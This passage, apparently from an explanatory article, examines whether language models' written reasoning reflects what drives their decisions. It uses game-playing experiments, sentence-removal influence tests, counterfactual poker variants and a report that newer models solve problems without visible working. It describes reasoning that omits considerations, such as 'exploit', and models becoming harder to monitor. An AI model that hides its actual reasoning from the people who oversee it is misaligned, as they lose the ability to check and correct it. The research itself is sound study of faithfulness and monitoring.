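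The model played 250 games against five kinds of opponent, each with a fixed strategy that it wasn't told. After every sentence of its reasoning, the researchers stopped it and measured how likely it was to name each type of opponent and to choose each action. They also removed sentences one at a time. If $p_t$ is the model's prediction for the next word at position $t$ and $p_t^{(-i)}$ is its prediction without sentence $i$, the influence of sentence $i$ on a later sentence $j$ is the average difference over that sentence,

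$$I(i \to j) = \frac{1}{|j|}\sum_{t \in j} D\big(p_t,\, p_t^{(-i)}\big),$$

where $|j|$ is the sentence's length and $D$ is zero when the two predictions are identical.

In one round against an opponent that always cooperated, the model's first ten sentences mostly repeated the prompt. In the eleventh, the model noted that the opponent had been cooperating consistently, and removing that sentence changed the predictions for later sentences about the opponent. The model had identified the opponent by about the thirty-fourth sentence. Within about five more, it had switched to defecting, the best response to an opponent that always cooperates.

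The model typically settled on a view of its opponent first, after 29% to 88% of its reasoning depending on the opponent, and settled on an action only near the end, at a median of 98%. This suggests the reasoning wasn't a justification for a move the model had already chosen.

The clearest sign that the reasoning mattered is that it sometimes made the model play worse. One opponent used tit for tat, copying the model's previous action, so the best response was to cooperate. The average probability the model gave to cooperating fell from 0.71 before reasoning to 0.35 after. In 94.6% of the rounds where the model settled on the wrong opponent, it had identified the right one earlier.

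Some of this happens because the model saw only the last ten rounds. If both players had defected in all ten, an opponent playing tit for tat would look exactly like one that always defects. The model could not infer the earlier round that distinguished them, so "my opponent always defects" could faithfully report a mistaken belief.

The removal test is also limited because it measures a sentence's effect on later text, and a sentence could change the wording of the next paragraph without affecting the move. Showing that a sentence in an explanation mattered to the action would require removing it, letting the model redo the rest of its reasoning, and checking whether the action changed.

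The researchers also looked for ideas missing from the model's written reasoning, using a method that estimates which words the network's internal numbers are pushing it towards. In 73.9% of rounds, words related to "exploit" ranked among the top 20 candidates somewhere in the network but never appeared in the written reasoning. The model may have been weighing the risk of exploitation without mentioning it. But these words are closely associated with the Prisoner's Dilemma and may have ranked highly for that reason alone. Leaving an idea out makes the reasoning unfaithful only if the idea affected the action, and the researchers didn't test whether suppressing these words would change a move.

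### What checks against the game can establish

Like the consistency checks on driving models, the checks in TriEx and QUACK can expose a false statement or a conflict between the stated reason and the move, but they can't show that the reason produced the move. Suppose the player with an equity of 0.20 folded to the 60-chip bet because it was too large for a weak hand, and said so. Another player might give the same explanation but fold to this opponent whatever the size of the bet. Both explanations would be grounded and consistent, and TriEx would count both as faithful, but only the first player's would give the actual reason for the fold.

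Reading more of a model's written reasoning helps only if the model does its thinking there. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, reports that newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their working. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's tests, GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems this way that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model could solve problems that would take about 6 minutes.

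Changing the game avoids this problem because it tests the stated reason even if the model didn't write down how it decided. If the opponent had bet 20 chips instead of 60, the pot odds would have been $20/160 = 0.125$, well below the player's equity, and calling would have gained 12 chips on average. A player who folded because of the pot odds should now call, but one who always folds to this opponent would still fold, so its explanation would fail the test.

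The experimenter needs a second change, since a player that folds to any bet above 50 chips would also call the smaller bet. One option is to keep the bet at 60 and make the pot much larger. With 460 chips in the pot after the bet, the pot odds fall to about 0.115, so a player that compares the pot odds with its chance of winning should call, while one with a fixed limit of 50 chips would still fold. Each version would need many repetitions, because the players in TriEx changed between 15% and 29% of their moves when asked again with nothing changed.
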